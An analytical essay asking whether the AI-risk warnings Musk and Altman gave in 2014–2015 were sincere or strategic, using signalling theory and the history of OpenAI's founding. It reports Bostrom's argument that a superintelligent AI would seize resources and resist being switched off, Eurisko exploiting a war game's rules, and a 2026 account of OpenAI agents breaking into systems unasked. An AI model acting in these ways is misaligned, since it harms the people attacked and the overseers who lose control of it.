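# Were the 2014–2015 AI risk warnings of future lab founders sincere or strategic?

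## The warnings and three explanations of them

In 2014 and 2015 the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Sam Altman warned in public that artificial intelligence might one day wipe out humanity. In December 2015 they launched OpenAI, a laboratory for building the kind of AI they had warned about. Observers have disagreed ever since about why they gave the warnings. Musk and Altman may have believed them. They may have used them to attract researchers, donors and goodwill to a new organisation. Or they may have wanted rules, or a say over rules, that would most restrict Google, which then led the field.

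Neither man ran an AI laboratory when he first warned about AI. Musk ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Altman was president of Y Combinator, a firm that gives start-ups money and advice in return for shares. Three colleagues from OpenAI's early years serve as comparisons. Dario Amodei began his career as a biologist, moved into AI in 2014, and worked for the Chinese company Baidu and then for Google before joining OpenAI. He later left to co-found its rival Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever was a researcher at Google until OpenAI hired him. Greg Brockman was chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe until 2015.

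### The argument behind the warnings

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. The term is loosely defined, as the Associated Press noted in ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. Altman called it superhuman machine intelligence in his 2015 essays. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in 2002, according to *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile published less than three weeks before OpenAI's launch.

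Musk and Altman both drew on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argues roughly that once a machine can do intellectual work as well as people, it can also design AI, so it can improve itself, and each improvement makes it better at finding the next. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, had already called this an "intelligence explosion". Whatever goal the resulting machine has, even winning a game, it will do better with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off, so it has reasons to collect resources and resist its operators. Nothing in the process guarantees that it will also have human scruples.

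Eurisko, a 1981 program that taught itself a naval war game over ten thousand matches, is a small-scale example. It settled on a fleet of thousands of tiny immobile ships, most of them expendable, and beat its human opponents at a national tournament. The next year it won again by sinking its own damaged ships. Eurisko was nowhere near superintelligent, and Bostrom worries about the same indifference in a machine that was. He suspects that learning to control such a machine will take longer than building it. There may also be little warning, because the village idiot and the genius are close together on the scale of possible minds, and slow progress could look harmless until just before it reached superintelligence.

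Bostrom estimates that if there is even a one per cent chance of a future with a vast number of digital minds, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion present-day lives. Someone who accepts the reasoning, even without taking the figures literally, may devote their career to the problem. They may also conclude that they should build the dangerous machine themselves before someone less careful does. Founding a laboratory is therefore compatible with believing the warning.

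In 2015 the argument had admirers in Silicon Valley but a poor reputation among AI researchers. Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates voiced much the same worry as Musk, and Hawking had no laboratory to staff, so a person could reach the belief without a business reason. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". Khatchadourian observed that those who saw no problem tended to work in AI. A founder who hoped to hire AI researchers could not count on talk of extinction to attract most of them.

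### Google's lead and the events of 2014–2015

Google bought DeepMind, a British company whose stated aim was general AI, in January 2014, reportedly for half a billion dollars. DeepMind had just published a program that learned to play seven Atari video games when instructed only to raise its score. It beat all earlier algorithms at six of the games and outplayed humans at three. DeepMind made the sale conditional on a ban on defence and espionage work and on an ethics board to oversee the research. By late 2015 it had more than a hundred researchers with doctorates, and Google may have employed more PhDs in deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent advances, than any other organisation. Google was therefore the incumbent. Any new laboratory would have to compete with it for researchers, and any new rule on advanced AI would probably affect it first.

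The main events up to the launch of OpenAI were these:

- August 2014: Musk recommends Bostrom's book on Twitter and writes: "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes."
- 24 October 2014: Musk tells a symposium at MIT, on the date that Neuron Makers' *Anti-hype* gives, that with AI "we are summoning the demon". The line lasted: Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'*, chose it as a quote of the day.
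- January 2015: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk, brings AI researchers together in Puerto Rico. Many sign an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Musk pledges $10 million for research on AI safety.
- February 2015: Altman, in the first of two essays on his blog, calls superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".
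- June 2015: Altman says in public that AI will most likely "lead to the end of the world", words that Wright (2026), in *The Doomsday Warnings AI CEOs Gave When They First Founded Their Companies*, later dug up again.
- 11 December 2015: Musk, Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and others announce OpenAI as a nonprofit.

### Why the question came back in 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than ten per cent. On 12 September Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI had begun to speed up the development of its next generation, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into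 computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

ABC7 reported that Altman agreed development "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Musk, whose company SpaceX now has its own AI models, first called Coxon's resignation part of a "psy op". But within days he endorsed Amodei's proposal and, as *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) recounts, credited himself with having sounded the alarm "for a long time".

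The timing made people suspicious because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company asking for a slower race was winning it. Senator Bernie Moreno objected to Amodei's "alarmist approach" ahead of the share sale, according to Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’*. The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *The Big Whine*, asked how Musk, Altman and Amodei profited from the warnings, and why men with such fears did not shut their companies down. But on 11 September Altman dropped OpenAI's plan to go public in 2026 and gave the safety concerns as his reason, which is hard to reconcile with a scheme to inflate share prices.

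Both camps then turned to the founding years for evidence. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) cited Musk's old warnings, and OpenAI's founding as a competitor to DeepMind, as early examples of a habit that has served the business well. Defenders of the founders cited old warnings as proof that the founders feared AI before they had a business in it. The lawsuit Musk v. Altman, which went to trial the same year, had meanwhile made private emails and diaries from the period public, so both sides could use more than speeches and blog posts.

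### Conviction, recruitment, regulation

On the conviction reading, the founders issued the warnings because they believed them. Its most emphatic defender is the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026). In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, he rejects the rival explanations that the companies are hyping their product, distracting the public from nearer harms or seeking favourable regulation. He argues that experts with no company to promote are just as worried, and that the heads of the companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. He adds that the supposed plots would be incredibly dumb.

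Alexander's evidence that experts are worried comes mainly from a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half of whom saw at least a ten per cent chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. The survey makes it easier to believe that any particular founder shares the worry, but it came nine years too late to describe the profession that Musk and Altman were addressing. His point about timing works well for Amodei, whom he finds debating the danger in 2013, before Amodei worked in technology. It works less well for Altman, who published his first essay on the subject about ten months before OpenAI's launch. Someone already planning a laboratory might begin by promoting its cause, so the order of events supports the conviction reading only if Altman feared AI before he planned the laboratory.

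People can sincerely believe a warning and still use it to sell something. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the story of a corporate publicity stunt is "demonstrably false", but he acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype a product.

The recruitment reading is that the warnings were a way to win researchers, donors and public goodwill. Karen Hao, the journalist who wrote *Empire of AI* (2025), gives the best-known version in *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, a 2025 Democracy Now! interview rebroadcast in July 2026. She says Altman came late to the field, when Google already had much of the best talent and more capital than he could match. In her account, he needed something else to attract people, so he made OpenAI a nonprofit with a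 compelling mission. Hao connects this with a 2013 blog post in which Altman repeated a saying that the most successful people build religions, and added that the best way to build one seemed to be to build a company.

Hao is describing the design of an organisation there, and applying her account to the earlier essays and speeches takes a further inference that a reasonable person could decline to make. She also says that scientists looked down on the term AGI at the time, and that OpenAI took in a small group of people who already believed in it. A founder who shares a belief can recruit with it at least as well as one who fakes it. Amodei (2026) reports the same effect at his own company, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of the thousands of people Anthropic recruited came because they knew it for some responsible practice. A reputation for caution therefore does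 attract staff, but it would have done so whether Altman was sincere or calculating.

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Michael Serazio (2026) extends the idea to customers and investors. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails. He thinks the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", and that they can be alarm and advertising at once. Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, also holds that stories of disaster attract press coverage and impress investors. Seymour uses the scholar Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that both relies on hype and adds to it, but he does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith.

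These critics mostly describe what the warnings accomplish, and several leave open why anyone issues them. Their examples also fit 2026 better than 2015. When OpenAI was founded, it had no product or shares to sell. If the warnings were a pitch, they were aimed at a few dozen sought-after researchers and some very rich donors.

According to Alexander, the regulatory explanation is the most popular of the cynical ones. If AI is too dangerous for general use, governments may entrust it to a few large, well-connected companies and ban everyone else. The venture capitalist Roger McNamee made this accusation on television in September 2026. In remarks quoted by Legum, he said that Anthropic and OpenAI were in "panic mode" over cheaper competitors and wanted the government to ban rival open-source models (which anyone can download and run) in the name of safety. Amodei acknowledges that his company's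 support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture, in which a firm shapes its industry's rules to its own advantage.

In that form, the 2026 accusation cannot apply to Musk and Altman in 2015, because they had no lead to protect. The version that could apply is that they were outsiders seeking rules that would burden Google more than them, or that would give them a role in writing those rules.

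The journalist Garrison Lovely takes a position between the camps. He thinks OpenAI has probably gained more than anyone from talk of extinction, and he has documented how Altman's public statements became more optimistic as the company grew. Even so, he guesses that Altman believed what he said in 2015, since Bostrom's book had come out the year before and the view was not a surprising one for Altman to hold. On Lovely's account, Altman may have been sincere at first and opportunistic later. Lovely also notes that the heads of the biggest technology companies have mostly dismissed the idea of extinction, which is strange if talk of it sells technology. This is evidence against the sales-pitch explanation for established firms, but weaker evidence against it for a newcomer in 2015. A newcomer had to recruit people away from Google, so a grand cause was useful to it in a way that it was not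 to Google.

### An idea older than the companies

Some people make a cruder claim, that the chief executives made up the whole danger. Katja Grace, who has worked on AI risk for most of her career, answers it in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* with a year-by-year account of what she was doing. In 2008 she tried to contact Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, to ask why he thought the problem was worth a life's work. In 2009 she went to stay with the people in the southern San Francisco Bay Area who worried about it, and found about twenty of them. DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. In 2014, the year of Musk's first warnings, she was running an online reading group on Bostrom's book.

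The idea is much older than Grace's circle. Turing said in 1951 that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that complete obedience and complete intelligence do not go together. I. J. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention humanity need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to explain how to control it.

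That is enough to refute the claim that the idea was invented to hype the companies, but it does not tell us what any one founder believed. A reader who commented on Grace's essay made this distinction, writing that the idea was obviously not invented for hype but that they could not immediately say nobody was using it that way. By 2014 a best-selling book explained the argument, and a community of people had arranged their careers around it. Both a sincere convert and an opportunist looking for a cause and a pool of recruits could have taken it up.

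Another reader of Grace's essay suggests a selection effect. People who expect AI to be a very big deal are more likely to found AI companies, so the heads of these companies should worry about it more than most executives do, even if they aren't plotting anything. The same reader also finds the topic rather convenient for them, because it implies that AI deserves huge investment without sounding self-serving. This effect would produce some frightened founders, but it doesn't establish whether Musk and Altman were among them.

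## What evidence can separate belief from positioning

Whether a founder's warning was sincere is really two questions. Did he believe it? And would he have given it if it had brought him nothing? The two answers can differ, as a more ordinary warning about fire shows:

| | The warning brings him something | The warning brings him nothing |
|---|---|---|
| He believes it | A maker of smoke alarms who is afraid of fires | A neighbour who smells smoke and shouts |
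| He does not believe it | A salesman who invents a fire risk | A gossip who repeats an alarming rumour |

Proof that a warning benefited the speaker doesn't show whether he believed it. If Karen Hao is right that OpenAI's mission helped it recruit, Musk and Altman both benefited from their warnings, but we still don't know whether they were afraid.

A founder could have believed the warning and still voiced it for strategic reasons. The smoke-alarm maker may truly fear fires, yet never have mentioned them when he sold bicycles. The conviction reading requires that a founder believed the warning and spoke because of that belief. If he believed it but spoke up only once he had a laboratory to staff, the recruitment reading fits better, even though he never said anything he thought false.

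People can also talk themselves into beliefs that benefit them. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, argue that humans evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. Someone who believes his own story shows none of the signs that give a liar away. He also avoids the mental effort of lying, and other people may punish him less if the story turns out to be false. The theory is hard to test. Even commentators who wanted to build on it noted that most of the evidence concerned what happens inside one person's mind, and that few studies examined whether self-deceivers fool other people.

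A founder who had convinced himself of the danger because the fear was useful would really be afraid, so even his diary would not distinguish him from other believers. Only evidence gathered over years might do so. His fear should fade when it becomes inconvenient, for instance once he has customers who don't want to hear about extinction. Garrison Lovely's finding that Altman's public statements became more optimistic as OpenAI grew is the kind of pattern to look for, though a founder would also become more optimistic if his AI systems behaved better than he had expected.

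### What talk can reveal

Economists would class a speech about the end of the world as cheap talk, because believers and non-believers can make it equally easily. Cheap talk can still be informative. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel modelled a speaker who knows something his listener doesn't and can say whatever he likes. In their model, the listener can learn more from the speaker's words when their interests are more closely aligned.

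Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain the idea with a job applicant called Sally. If she is able, a demanding job is worth 2 to her and an easy one, which would bore her, is worth 0. If she is less able, the demanding job is worth 0 and the easy one 1. The employer also wants her in the job that suits her ability, so it can believe her when she says how able she is. If the demanding job instead pays enough to be worth 2 to Sally whatever her ability, she will claim to be able in either case, and the employer will learn nothing from the claim.

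Most real speakers fall between these two cases because they want to exaggerate, but only somewhat. Suppose a founder's worry about AI is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and he wants his audience to think it is one point higher than it is. The audience can't just subtract a point, because he would then add another. In the simplest version of the model, he can credibly convey only whether his worry is above or below 3, and the audience guesses the middle of that range, 6.5 or 1.5. A founder at exactly 3 wants the audience to think 4, which is 2.5 points from either guess, so he doesn't mind which message he sends. Anyone less worried prefers the lower guess, because the higher one overshoots by too much. If founders wanted to look 2.5 points more worried than they were, the audience could learn nothing about their worry from what they said.

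Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence may therefore be better evidence that he was worried than of how worried he was. That would be compatible with the exaggeration that David Krueger conceded to the Canadian parliamentarians.

The model assumes a speaker who lies whenever lying helps her, but Farrell and Rabin note that some people tell the truth despite an incentive to lie. They recommend starting from the ordinary meaning of what someone says and then asking why the speaker would want the listener to believe it. A public warning therefore deserves a little weight even when a dishonest speaker could have given the same one.

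### Ranking the records by audience

A record's value as evidence depends on whom its writer hoped to convince. Speeches and published essays are the weakest evidence. They reach possible recruits, donors, officials and journalists at once, so almost any of the motives under discussion could have produced them.

An email to a possible donor ranks only slightly higher. People tend to trust private statements, but even without a public audience, the writer is addressing the person they most need to please, someone with money to give. Patell and Guest (2026) describe private diplomatic assurances as a standard example of cheap talk in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to crush them.

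The email is even weaker evidence if the donor already fears AI. A writer who didn't share the fear would not want the donor to know that, so the case only resembles Sally's easy one, in which applicant and employer want the same thing. An opportunist who had read the donor's speeches would be almost as likely as a believer to write that he is frightened too. The email should therefore hardly change anyone's mind. An email that told the same donor something unwelcome, such as that he was exaggerating the danger or that his favourite remedy would not work, would be much better evidence of what its writer thought.

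Emails among partners are stronger evidence, because partners act on what they tell each other. A founder who misleads his colleagues about what he wants may find them building the wrong thing, so he has less reason to lie. But partners also recruit one another, especially in the first months, and bargain over jobs and control. Musk was both a partner and a donor at OpenAI, so an email to him may be a frank message to a colleague, an appeal for funds, or both.

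A diary is the strongest evidence of what someone believed. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) distinguishes signals, which people can alter, from indices such as age, which they can't. A writer can alter what he puts in a diary, but he has little reason to if he expects no readers, so a diary is closer to an index than any other document. That is why Greg Brockman's diary attracted so much attention when Musk v. Altman made it public. But some writers expect biographers or lawyers to read their diaries, and a self-deceived writer will sincerely record a belief that serves his interests. People also tend to write about what is bothering them that evening, so a week of entries about money doesn't show that the writer had stopped worrying about extinction.

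Sworn testimony doesn't fit neatly into this order. The economics paper *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places talk in which lying carries no penalty at one extreme and talk in which lying is impossible at the other. Testimony under oath falls between the two because perjury is a crime. But it is hard to prove that a witness misdescribed what he believed eleven years earlier, and the witnesses in a lawsuit usually want one side to win. Testimony is most useful for facts that other people can check, such as who sent what to whom and when.

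### Signals that cost something

A costly signal is an action that would be too expensive for someone who did not hold the belief it expresses. Spence shows that a signal separates people only if it costs less for those who have the quality it signals. In his example, an employer can't distinguish workers worth 1 to the firm from workers worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5.

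Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 to earn an extra 1, so he doesn't buy the education. The more productive worker spends only 0.75 for the same extra 1, so he does. The employer can now tell them apart, even if the education taught them nothing. Any threshold between 1 and 2 works. If the threshold falls below 1, both workers buy the education and the employer can't tell them apart.

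A gift to outside safety researchers can be evidence of belief in the same way. A believer gets research he wants as well as a better reputation, while a non-believer gets only the reputation. Musk's pledge of $10 million is therefore evidence of belief only if a non-believer in his position would have valued the publicity and goodwill at less than $10 million. Starting a laboratory costs more but is weaker evidence, because someone who thought AI harmless and profitable would have at least as much reason to start one.

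Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) sort such signals into four kinds in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. The scheme goes back to Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), which classified signals by when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on the sender's later actions. The examples in the fourth column below come from the CSET report, and those in the last column are hypothetical.

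| Kind | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Example in AI | What a founder might do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: he pays only if he breaks his word | A public commitment to test and evaluate AI models | Promise in public to publish all research |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities | Give money to outside researchers |
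| Instalment costs | Over time | No | Tools that account for how data centres use AI chips | Commit to paying a safety team for years |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes: he recovers some of it by following through | Investment in more interpretable AI models | Leave a deposit that he forfeits if he breaks a promise |

Real actions often involve more than one kind of cost. In Quek's example of an American nuclear base abroad, building the base is a sunk cost and maintaining it is an instalment cost. To illustrate reducible costs, he says that a good way to threaten to move out after a quarrel is to have already packed your bags. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner found an instalment cost in Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable one.

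Quek also tested which signals people believe. He told 1,707 American adults that one country had threatened to go to war with another over a piece of territory, and asked how likely it was to carry out the threat. He varied the type of cost attached to the threat and set its size at 0, 2 or 10. For sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs, only the large cost made the threat more credible. Reducible costs raised credibility even when they were small. These results measure what an audience believes, not whether the sender of a costly signal means it, so a dishonest sender could use them as well as an honest one.

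Even a very expensive signal can fail to show sincerity if the sender expects a large enough prize. Patell and Guest argue that sunk costs would do little to show a rival that the United States meant no harm, because an aggressive country on its way to overwhelming power would gladly accept them and wait. Similarly, a founder who expected to control AGI could treat a gift of any ordinary size as a business expense. But to value the prize that highly, he would have to believe that AGI was possible and enormously powerful, which is half of the warning. So the insincere founder to look for in 2015 is one who expected AGI to be powerful but didn't worry about the danger, more than one who thought the whole subject was nonsense.

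How costly a signal is also depends on who hears it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) examines how easily a developer can send a signal without doing what it stands for, and how the signal's meaning changes with context and over time. In 2014, talk of extinction could lose a speaker respect among AI researchers and gain him respect among readers of Bostrom. The same statement could therefore be a mildly costly signal to one audience and a costless one to another. Some people also bear such costs without meaning to signal anything, as CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* notes, and companies may judge costs differently from governments.

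### What the regulatory reading needs

The regulatory reading concerns gains from rules that burden rivals more than the speaker. Economists have studied how such gains arise in other industries.

The best-known account is *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) by the economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. Baptists supported laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same laws because the closures removed their legal competition. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to act, and the bootleggers made money. Nobody in the story has to lie. The Baptists are sincere, and the bootleggers' support for the laws doesn't show that the Baptists are wrong about drinking.

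Sixteen years later, Yandle added in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that bootleggers care more about the details of a rule than its principle. They would not support a ban on drinking on Sundays, because they want to limit competition, not consumption. He recommends looking for clues such as stricter standards for new plants than for old ones, exemptions for existing firms, and rules that prescribe a particular technology. A 1977 American clean-air law required every new coal-fired power plant to install costly scrubbers, even if it burned cleaner coal. Producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states celebrated, and so did most environmental groups. Yandle also describes bootleggers "in Baptist costumes", such as the corn growers who defended their ethanol subsidy in 1998 by talking about global warming.

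The gain in these cases comes from raising rivals' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) formalized the idea. A firm that cuts prices to ruin its competitors loses money until they give up, but a firm that raises their costs can profit immediately, even if they stay in business. A compulsory product standard may shut rivals out while costing its sponsor almost nothing. The sponsor can profit even when it bears some of the burden, as in Yandle's example of the northern spotted owl. The timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres to protect the bird, but the same effort closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging. Lumber prices soared, and the company's quarterly profit rose by 81 per cent.

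Salop and Scheffman's model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small rivals. The strategy pays if it pushes up the market price by more than it pushes up the dominant firm's own average cost. In symbols, with the firm's output held constant, it pays when

ΔAC < ΔMC ÷ [1 + d ÷ ((1 − s) × r)]

Here ΔAC is the rise in the firm's average cost, ΔMC is the rise in its rivals' cost of producing one more unit, and s is the firm's market share. The variables d and r measure how strongly demand and the rivals' supply respond to price. If the firm has half the market and d equals r, the right-hand side is a third of ΔMC. A rule that adds $9 a unit to the rivals' costs would then profit the firm as long as it added less than $3 a unit to the firm's own.

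The model does not transfer directly to 2015. Google was the dominant firm, and Musk and Altman were at most future members of the fringe. Nobody was selling AGI, so a rule could not raise its price. The regulatory reading therefore requires some other benefit, such as time to catch up while Google worked on compliance, or a seat on the body that wrote the rules. It also requires that the speaker asked for an actual rule and expected it to spare his own plans.

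A founder's support for a rule that fell mainly on Google would not be enough to show that his warnings were strategic, because someone who sincerely feared advanced AI would also want to restrain whoever was closest to building it, and in 2015 that was Google. Provisions that matter for competition and do little for safety are more useful evidence. A small laboratory might reasonably be exempt from a rule because it can't yet build anything dangerous. An exemption that continued after it had caught up would be much harder to defend, and a founder who pressed for one would look self-interested. He would look more sincere if he asked for limits on his own laboratory and kept asking after it had become the leader.

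### Timing and consistency

Two other tests need no economics. One asks whether the warning came before the interest, as Amodei's did in 2013.

As with Altman's first essay, it is hard to tell when the interest began. The interest also need not be financial, since a rich man may enjoy being the person who saw the danger first. The test can also make a sincere person look strategic. Someone who becomes convinced that AI is dangerous may start a laboratory for that reason and talk about the danger more often afterwards. Most of his warnings would then come after the interest, even though the belief caused both.

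People also change, which creates what Patell and Guest call the problem of type shift: a signal that would be convincing from someone with fixed aims may be unconvincing from someone whose aims can change, particularly if he is about to become powerful. This limits what we can infer about a founder's beliefs in 2015 from his behavior in 2026, and the reverse. He may have been frightened in 2015 and still behaved recklessly in 2026, or he may have stopped worrying by then but continued to talk about the risk in the same terms.

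The other test is whether a founder told different audiences the same thing, which is most useful when those audiences wanted to hear different things. A founder might call AI an extinction risk in an essay, tell investors the same although it may put them off, and repeat it to a colleague who thinks the idea is silly. An opportunist would have dropped the subject at least once. Patell and Guest reason similarly about diplomacy, where repeated statements of the same goals are noisy evidence but still have some value.

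However, a disciplined liar will also pass the consistency test, as will people who have deceived themselves. Honest people sometimes fail it because they adjust their tone to their listeners, leave out what a listener already knows, and avoid repeatedly frightening their employees. It is a contradiction to tell one donor that the danger is close and another, in the same month, that it is centuries away, but not to leave extinction out of an email about salaries.

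### Putting numbers on it

GreaterWrong's *Signaling* quotes Scott Alexander, writing under his old pen name Yvain, who defines a signal as an action "more likely or less costly if the information is true" than if it is false. On this definition, every record discussed so far has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Independent pieces of evidence can be combined by multiplying the initial odds that the hypothesis is true by each ratio.

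The following example is illustrative, and nobody has measured these numbers for Musk, Altman or anyone else. It concerns only whether a speaker believed in the danger, not whether he would have spoken with nothing to gain. Begin with even odds, 1 to 1, and suppose that he left behind a public essay, a gift to outside researchers and a frightened diary entry:

- **Essay:** 60 per cent of believers in his position would write it, and 50 per cent of non-believers, so the ratio is 1.2.
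- **Gift:** 30 per cent of believers would make it, and 10 per cent of non-believers, so the ratio is 3.
- **Diary entry:** 25 per cent of believers would write it, and 5 per cent of non-believers, so the ratio is 5.

If the three records are independent, the odds become 1.2 × 3 × 5 = 18 to 1, or a probability of about 95 per cent. Of every 10,000 believers, 450 would leave all three records, compared with 25 of every 10,000 non-believers.

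A more suspicious reader might regard the essay as nearly worthless evidence, the gift as good publicity and the diary as partly written for posterity. If that reader starts from even odds and assigns the three records ratios of 1.1, 1.5 and 2, the odds of belief become 3.3 to 1, or about 77 per cent. The result also depends on the starting odds. Someone who began at 4 to 1 against belief would reach 82 per cent with the generous ratios and 45 per cent with the suspicious ones. Two reasonable people can therefore disagree about whether the speaker was probably sincere, even with the same three records.

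Multiplying the ratios is a mistake when the pieces of evidence share a cause. The speaker might have made a single decision to take up AI safety, which led to the essay, the gift and the diary entry. If the generous percentages stay the same, but everyone who writes the diary entry also makes the gift and writes the essay, all three records turn up for 2,500 out of 10,000 believers and 500 out of 10,000 non-believers. The odds that he believed the warning are then 5 to 1, a probability of about 83 per cent, which is what the diary entry would have given by itself. The chance that he did not believe it rises from one in nineteen to one in six.

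To avoid counting the same evidence twice, we can ask how much more likely a believer would be to produce each new record than a non-believer with the same earlier records. A speech given ten times is little more evidence than the same speech given once, but treating each as independent evidence with a ratio of 1.2 would give a combined ratio of about 6 to 1. The records from 2014 and 2015 are easy to double count this way because Musk's first warnings, his pledge to researchers, Altman's essays and the launch of OpenAI all fall within about sixteen months.

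## Elon Musk's warnings, his DeepMind stake and his gift to safety research

Musk invested in AI before he warned the public about it. *The control key* (TIME, 2023), an extract from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, describes a conversation about the danger of AI between Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind. Musk decided that Hassabis might be right and promptly invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor the company. A few weeks later he described it to his friend Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, which later bought DeepMind.

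Musk gave the same reason publicly in a CNBC interview on 17 June 2014, which Weiss (2014) reported the next day in *Elon Musk*. He said he had bought into DeepMind and Vicarious, another AI start-up, to "keep an eye on what's going on" rather than to make a return. He brought up the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer network tries to exterminate humanity. He told the interviewers he didn't know what anyone could do about such a danger, and when they suggested escaping to Mars, he said the AI would follow.

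Musk had no remedy to offer, whereas people who use fear to sell one normally have it ready. He even undercut his own case for SpaceX, which he has long promoted as insurance for the human species. The interview is therefore slightly better evidence that he believed his warnings than most public statements would be.

Musk's shareholdings are weak evidence of his motives. An investor worried about AI, an investor seeking profit and a future competitor would all want to know what DeepMind was doing. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, invested in Vicarious in the same $40 million round as Musk, but called Musk's fears "hysterical" two years later.

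Musk's attempt to stop Google's purchase of DeepMind is more informative. When he heard of the plan at the end of 2013, he and his friend Luke Nosek tried to raise the money to prevent it. They called Hassabis on Skype from a closet at a Los Angeles party and spent an hour urging him not to sell. According to TIME, Musk argued that Page should not control the future of AI. Musk would presumably have profited from the sale, so he was acting against his interest as a shareholder. But he would have done the same if he had wanted DeepMind for himself.

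### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk often stayed at Page's house in Palo Alto, and by Isaacson's account he raised the dangers of AI there almost obsessively. At some point the two men had an argument that Musk now treats as the origin of OpenAI. Three accounts of it disagree about the date:

| Account | When and where | Page's position | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaacson's biography (2023) | Musk's 2013 birthday party in Napa Valley | Machines that surpassed humans would be the next stage of evolution | Musk tried to keep DeepMind from Google |
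| The New York Times (December 2023) | Musk's 44th birthday party, in July 2015 | Humans would merge with machines, many intelligences would compete, and the best would win | Musk later called the insult "the last straw" |
| Musk's testimony (April 2026) | A meeting in 2015 | AI would bring utopia | OpenAI |

The accounts agree that Page insulted Musk by calling him a "speciesist" (the spelling varies), meaning someone biased in favour of his own species. In the version TIME printed, Musk had called human consciousness a precious flicker of light, which Page thought sentimental. Page asked why a machine's consciousness would be worth any less, if a machine could be conscious too.

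Musk went further on the witness stand than his biographer did. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes him telling the jury that OpenAI exists because of Page's insult. Courthouse News' *Musk takes the stand in AI war against Altman* describes him as monotone for most of the day and most animated on this subject. He recalled thinking "This is nuts" and said the remark made him worry about Google's lead.

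The date of the quarrel affects what it could have caused. If it happened in 2013, it came before all of Musk's public warnings and would explain why he tried to keep DeepMind away from Page. But it would then have taken two years to lead to OpenAI, and the two men seem to have stayed friends. In 2014 Page said publicly that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity, because Musk wanted to go to Mars "to back up humanity". Fortune (2023), which cites the remark, places the real break later, when Musk hired Ilya Sutskever away from Google.

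A quarrel in July 2015 might have hardened Musk's resolve, but it could not have given him the idea for a new laboratory. Emails from the lawsuit show that Altman proposed one to him on 25 May 2015 and that Musk agreed to Altman's outline on 24 June. Musk's testimony fits these dates best if the quarrel took place in the first months of 2015, or if he has merged several quarrels into one. The second possibility is quite likely, given how often the argument seems to have recurred.

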